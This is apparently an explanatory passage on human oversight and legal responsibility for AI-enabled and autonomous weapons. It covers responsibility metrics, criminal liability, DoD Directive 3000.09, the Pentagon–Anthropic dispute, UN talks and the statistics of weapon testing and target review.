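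Douer and Meyer rescaled the last two columns and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. In the original scores, however, the ratings of another person's responsibility are consistently higher. Students may think that someone can remain responsible for a process while contributing little to it, or they may judge other people more strictly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the question about another person was also worded differently.

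The main objection to using this measure to assign blame is that causing something and being to blame for it are different. The formula gives a score of zero both to an operator who approves everything without looking and to one who checks every case carefully and finds that the machine was right each time. Someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100%. A guard who sleeps through a burglary is to blame for contributing nothing to the outcome.

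Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. They suggest using the measure to reveal when these differ. If an army calls somebody a supervisor but that person's predicted share of causal responsibility is 3%, the army can expect them to become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little control over, and can change the job before anyone dies.

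The measure is also an average over many cases, while inquiries usually concern one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds two measures for a single past event. Douer and Meyer also describe an older method, which counts how many other decisions would have had to be different before this person's decision could change the outcome. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). Suppose three officers approve an attack. If each had a veto, any one of them could have stopped it, so N is zero and each scores 1. If the attack needed only two votes, one other officer would have had to vote against it before any single vote could stop it, so each scores one half. Under this method, adding people with vetoes does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

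### Criminal liability for errors made through a machine

Criminal law mainly concerns what a person intended or knew. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so any account of how courts would treat such a case is partly a prediction.

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally. According to Bo, such crimes currently require direct intent, meaning that the person aimed to attack civilians. The commander in the lorry case wanted to hit military lorries, so the driver's death would not count. The statute also covers attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This second offence fits the commander better if the road is busy. If 50 civilian lorries pass, the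 chance of at least one wrong selection is 64%, and if 500 pass it is over 99.99%. With 500 lorries, a prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the weapon would attack civilians, though not which ones, but would still have to show that the harm was clearly excessive.

Recklessness is a lower standard, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. In 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, that attacking civilians "wilfully" included doing so recklessly but not negligently. Bo expects the law on AI-enabled attacks to focus more on knowledge and risk-taking, so that cases would depend on whether the user could foresee and understand the danger. The UN experts who examined the strike on the school at Minab already reasoned similarly, relying on the attackers' awareness of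 a substantial risk.

Under such a standard, a measured error rate becomes evidence of what the commander knew. The commander knew about the 2%, and would be reckless if they also knew that the road was busy and had no good reason to use the weapon there. The standard could discourage testing, because a commander whose army has never measured the error rate can more easily deny knowing the risk. To prevent that, the law would have to treat using an untested weapon as reckless in itself.

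A person who makes an honest mistake usually lacks the intent that these crimes require. Heller, the legal scholar Bo was replying to, gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle after honestly mistaking it for an enemy tank. He argues that the law already leaves deaths from such mistakes unpunished, so autonomous weapons make matters worse only if they widen this gap. Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how commanders can blame the intelligence while those who prepared it blame pressure from commanders. When each side blames the other, calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole system.

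Under the court's statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it means that they lacked the required intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake may be enough even if it was careless. Some national laws also require the mistake to be reasonable, at least for certain offences. Whether it's reasonable to believe a machine depends on how common real targets are as well as on the machine. Suppose the roadside weapon detects every military lorry. On a road where one lorry in ten is military, 85% of the lorries it selects are military, but where one in 100 is, only 34% are. An operator who trusted the weapon would be making a reasonable mistake on the first road but not on the second, provided that somebody had told them what share of the lorries was military.

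In 2026 an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, described how little time a commander may have for such reasoning. In its scenario, a system supplied by an ally recommends a target with 0.94 confidence, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide, 30 of them for legal advice. The existing test is what a reasonable commander would have done, but the article notes that published Australian doctrine does not explain how to apply it to an AI recommendation. Even if the 0.94 is accurate, about one such target in 17 is wrong. If the commander approved seven targets like this and their errors were independent, there would be a 35% chance that at least one was wrong.

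Filler compares accepting a machine's recommendation without question to ordering an attack based on an unverified report. The comparison is fair if the commander had some way to check the recommendation. The commanders who reportedly approved the Minab target despite a warning would therefore struggle to argue that their mistake was reasonable.

Bo also expects more prosecutions for failing to act, because if machines select the targets and people supervise, the usual human fault will be failing to stop an attack. The law could then make operators a moral crumple zone, holding them liable for errors they had little power to prevent. An operator who has ten seconds to check a picture that cannot reveal the error has a duty to supervise but no real ability to do so. A fair rule would require both before holding the operator liable.

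Many writers hope to hold commanders responsible instead, through the doctrine of command responsibility. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, superiors can be responsible if they knew, or should have concluded from information they had, that a subordinate was going to commit a breach, and did not do what they could to prevent it. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro objects that a weapon is not a subordinate. If the operator committed no breach, the doctrine does not apply, and the commander would have to be charged for their own decision to use the weapon.

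It is unsettled whose act an attack is when a failure of the AI causes it. Bo cites Paola Gaeta, who doubts that such an attack counts as an act of the user. Programmers, and officials who wrongly certified a weapon as lawful, might be liable in some circumstances. But prosecutors would have to show that these people could have foreseen the result, perhaps years before it happened, and it may be impossible to establish why some kinds of AI acted as they did.

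Better records would help with part of this. The article on The Cove proposes recording, for each strike an AI recommended, the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Filler agrees that machines can leave a more detailed trail than people, but stresses that reconstructing a decision is different from having someone answer for it. In the lorry case, such a record would show that the operator let ten seconds pass. To judge the commander, investigators would also need to know what the army had learned about the traffic and why the commander chose that road.

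## Rules for human oversight and the testing behind them

Rules can require an army to find out a weapon's error rate before a commander decides where to use it. The main U.S. rules of this kind are in the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Above all, the directive requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate", and according to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive also does not require anyone to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains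 Widespread* pointed out that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the 2023 version keeps that approach. A commander's decision about where and for how long to release a weapon can therefore count as human judgment.

The requirements for testing are more specific. The armed forces must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input. Its displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, and their training must cover the weapon's limitations, which the training of Patriot crews in 2003 did not.

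Autonomous weapons also need approval from the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. They need a second approval before entering service, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. In each review, these officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and plan for use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially.

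Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people. Patriot and Aegis would mostly fall into the second group when they fire automatically. The exemption therefore covers the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of shooting down the wrong aircraft, though these systems still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

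The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a loophole and cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon when asked about the newer version of the directive. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the reviewers reject a weapon or how many errors they tolerate.

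The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. Under it, unintended engagements must be few enough to be "acceptable", and the head of research must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no thresholds. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, because an error rate that is harmless for a mine in deep water could be disastrous for a weapon used in a town. The reviewers could instead set a limit for each weapon and define it as a specific rate, such as wrong attacks per 1,000 civilian vehicles examined, so that testers would know how many trials to run.

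Another weakness is that the directive covers only weapons. Software that suggests targets to a person, as Maven does, seems to fall outside it. The Tomahawks that struck the school at Minab apparently went where people had sent them, so even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the president ordered a revision, argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would extend the testing requirements to the databases and software that produce a target list.

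### A revision past its deadline

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version apparently still applied.

The memorandum gives little indication of what the update will require of people. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and correct it as needed. That definition could be met by a human on the loop, or by an office that reviews results the next morning, too late to prevent any deaths the system had caused.

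The military's targeting doctrine has moved in a similar direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026. The revision says that people now start each action but describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts could both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the revision also covers future systems.

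Congress may write its own rules. According to Arms Control Today, a Senate committee approved detailed rules in its version of the annual defence bill, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and that it had not advanced by October. Meanwhile, the Pentagon aims for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

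### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who may decide that a model is too unreliable for a weapon. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude the company's models from defence systems and contract work.

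Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers AI not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the company's restrictions could cause a military operation to fail. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge wrote that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, rather than at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

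A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in a related case in August. The company has asked the full Washington court to rehear the appeal, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive before.

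One side worries that an unreliable model may attack something it should not, and the other that a restricted model may refuse to fire at a real missile. A model could have both faults, and a test for one would not reveal the other. The courts are deciding whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude the company, which doesn't require them to determine how common either error is.

### Two more years at the United Nations

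International rules are further off. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva. They agreed that government experts would spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

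The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The month before the conference, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few of them can block what most want. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

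The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. With a ban on targeting people, machines would not have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering, which is one of the hardest identification problems. That ban would not protect people inside a lorry mistaken for a military target. No weapon is perfectly predictable, so to apply the ban on unpredictable weapons, somebody would have to decide how many successful tests are enough.

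### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a weapon has the same probability of failure, p, in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how high p would have to be for that record to be a surprise, say one that would happen only 5% of the time. That means solving:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

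Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test series in 20 would finish without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
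| 17 | 16% | 160 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an army therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The true failure rate may be far below this upper bound. But an army that has run only 100 trials cannot statistically rule out a failure rate of 2%.

Thousands of live trials are not feasible for an expensive weapon. The American missile interceptors that Grego reviewed had been through 17 tests, and even if all 17 had succeeded, the results would have been compatible with a failure rate of 16%. A modest standard can be met with far fewer than thousands of trials. Analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps failed to identify 16% of objects correctly, so 18 trials without an error on the same kind of object would be enough to show that software did better.

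If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same bound of 0.1%. Discarding the failed series and starting again with an unchanged weapon would be cheating. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, a series of 3,000 trials has a 5% chance of having no failures, so a manufacturer that ran up to 14 series would have about an even chance of getting one without a failure.

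The number of independent trials can be hard to determine. In development tests, the automatic system that pulls F-16s away from the ground made 1,670 recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If every recovery was an independent trial, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.18%. But recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, the weather and often the terrain, so they may succeed or fail together. If each flight counts as one trial, the bound is 2.9%. The appropriate figure is probably between the two.

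The trials also have to include situations in which the weapon could make the error in question. Three thousand accurate shots at tanks on an empty range don't measure how often the weapon would attack a school bus. To show that this risk is no more than one in 1,000, testers would have to present the weapon with about 3,000 civilian vehicles, including those that look most like tanks, and it would have to attack none of them.

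### Why the bound expires

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose a weapon passes 1,000 trials in desert, 1,000 in snow and 1,000 in towns. If an army uses it equally in all three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the army uses it only in towns, only 1,000 of the trials are relevant and the bound is 0.3%. If the army uses it in jungle, the trials provide no bound, though engineers may have other reasons to expect the weapon to work. Maven's early algorithms had this problem in Ukraine because they were not adapted to snow or tanks.

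A failure rate measured in tests may also not hold in war, because testers choose the mix of situations, while an enemy looks for one in which the weapon fails and repeats it. The directive sensibly requires tests against an adaptive enemy, but these do not give a wartime failure rate either. A team that spends a month trying to fool the weapon may discover a decoy that works every time. Engineers can then repair the weakness, but nobody knows how often the enemy would find the same trick.

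Software updates can also invalidate the record. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour and that they retest it after changes. Both are reasonable, but they compete for time. A developer who updated the software every week, as the enemy changed its camouflage, would need to run about 430 trials a day to complete 3,000 on each version. Without those trials, anyone who relies on the old results is assuming that the update did not affect the behaviour measured in the earlier trials. That assumption may be safe if the update only changed the colour of a menu, but it is much less safe if engineers retrained the software that recognises targets.

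Simulation can supply the missing trials cheaply, and the directive encourages it. But three thousand clean runs in a simulator show only that the weapon seldom fails in the simulator. Testers need separate evidence that the simulator matches the battlefield in whatever respects cause failures before they can apply the result there. If the simulator's programmers did not think of tractors under tarpaulins, the simulated trials will not show how the weapon responds to them.

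Records from actual use avoid this problem, but they are useful only if somebody notices the errors. If every wrong attack by a weapon is discovered, 3,000 attacks with no known error give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its error rate. If only half are discovered, the bound is one in 500, and if only a tenth are, it is one in 100. Misidentified targets often go unnoticed, so a long record without complaints may be weak evidence that a weapon is accurate.

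The Pentagon may not always collect such records. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, which the department's 2021 guidelines encourage. Four said their requirements did not match the guidelines. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent more than 300. But the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so most teams probably get little help.

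### The argument that people cannot keep up

Testing the machine alone would matter less if a person could reliably catch its errors during an attack. Hill and Gerras, who first published their argument in 2024, think people will not be able to do this in a fast, intense war. They argue that a team of people and machines won't necessarily outperform either alone if the person's slowness damages the rest of the system. In their account, American policy is based on the expectation that the team will do better because people and machines each have abilities the other lacks.

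Even careful human review can introduce errors if software proposes targets faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose ten reviewers each take six minutes per target, so together they handle 100 an hour, while the software proposes 120. The backlog grows by 20 an hour. After ten hours, 200 targets are waiting, and a newly proposed one will wait two hours for review. By then a lorry may have left and a family may have moved in, so the reviewers would be approving outdated information. Hill and Gerras expect such delays to compound when each decision depends on earlier ones.

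The reviewers could clear the queue by spending five minutes on each target. Hill and Gerras predict shortcuts that are harder to see. A reviewer might approve 50 targets with one click, which formally keeps a human in the loop but in practice makes that person a supervisor. Staff might also lower the priority of some decisions, reduce the information on the screen, or let the software handle more cases without human review. Each change relieves pressure on the person who makes it but may surprise someone elsewhere who relies on the old settings.

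They compare such staff to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the women fall behind, they hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor is pleased to see none left over and has the belt sped up. An army could make the same mistake if it judged its reviewers by how many targets they cleared.

The argument relies on analogy and a few accounts from users of Israel's Lavender system, but experiments on automation bias make its description of human behaviour plausible. Its weakest premise is that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. That holds for an air-defence crew under missile attack, because the enemy sets the pace, but staff planning strikes on buildings usually have more choice. In the final part of their series, Hill and Gerras call for arms control as well as preparation, so they are not simply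 enthusiasts for autonomy.

### Where else people could exercise control

Most alternatives to approving each attack move the human decision to an earlier or later point.

Limits on area, time and type of target give a machine fewer chances to raise a false alarm, and they work best together. Suppose scouts see a tank formation that can move at 36 kilometres an hour. After five minutes the tanks could be anywhere within 3 kilometres of the sighting, an area of 28 square kilometres. After 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of 452 square kilometres. A weapon searching the larger area may examine 16 times as many civilian vehicles, so a strict time limit can prevent more errors than a large improvement in the software.

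Such limits could also have prevented the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, if investigators were right that the drone chose its own target. A rule that allowed only military vehicles as targets would have excluded propane tanks. But limits do not protect a civilian object that is inside the permitted area and resembles a permitted target. They also make weapons less effective, since one that must stop searching after five minutes will miss some enemy tanks.

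Commanders and engineers can exercise control during planning, when they have hours instead of seconds and can correct errors that no operator could detect during the attack. Before the 2003 war, planners could have narrowed Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile to the types Iraq might have had, and made sure that batteries loaded the missing identification codes. At Minab, somebody could have compared the database entry with a recent picture. This kind of control is compatible with Hill and Gerras's argument, which is about decisions made at the speed of the attack.

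Planners cannot respond to what happens after they set the criteria for an attack, such as a child walking into the target area or a crew abandoning its tank to surrender. A planner who sets a criterion too broadly may also cause the same wrong attack at every battery that uses it, whereas an operator who misjudges one object causes only one. Planned criteria should therefore get the kind of independent check that armies have traditionally reserved for individual targets.

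A slower tempo helps reviewers catch errors that take time to find. In the example of the queue, a commander could cap the software at 100 targets an hour and drop the least important sixth. Every remaining target would then get its full six minutes, and none would go out of date while waiting. The gain would be small if reviewers had only the evidence that misled the machine, but larger if they used the time to request a new image or telephone another unit. On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces gave up some review time to mount a larger assault.

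Slowing down is much riskier in missile defence, where a mandatory pause before each shot could let missiles through. Rules could reasonably require slower decisions for planned attacks while allowing faster ones for missile defence. The directive similarly exempts local defences from senior review.

Logging and later review come too late for the first victim of an error but can protect later ones, so they are most useful against faults that recur. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 came ten days after the first, so a review has to be fast and someone must have the authority to act on it. Reviewers can also use logs to find the shortcuts that Hill and Gerras predict, because logs can record how long each approval took, how many targets it covered and who changed a setting.

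An army could also measure its reviewers' error rates by slipping targets it knows to be wrong into the queue, blocking any attack on them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 60 out of 60, the 3/n rule would put the share they miss below 5%. That bound would hold only for errors like the planted ones and for the pace of work during the test. A fair test would have to include a few targets whose only fault is an old database entry.
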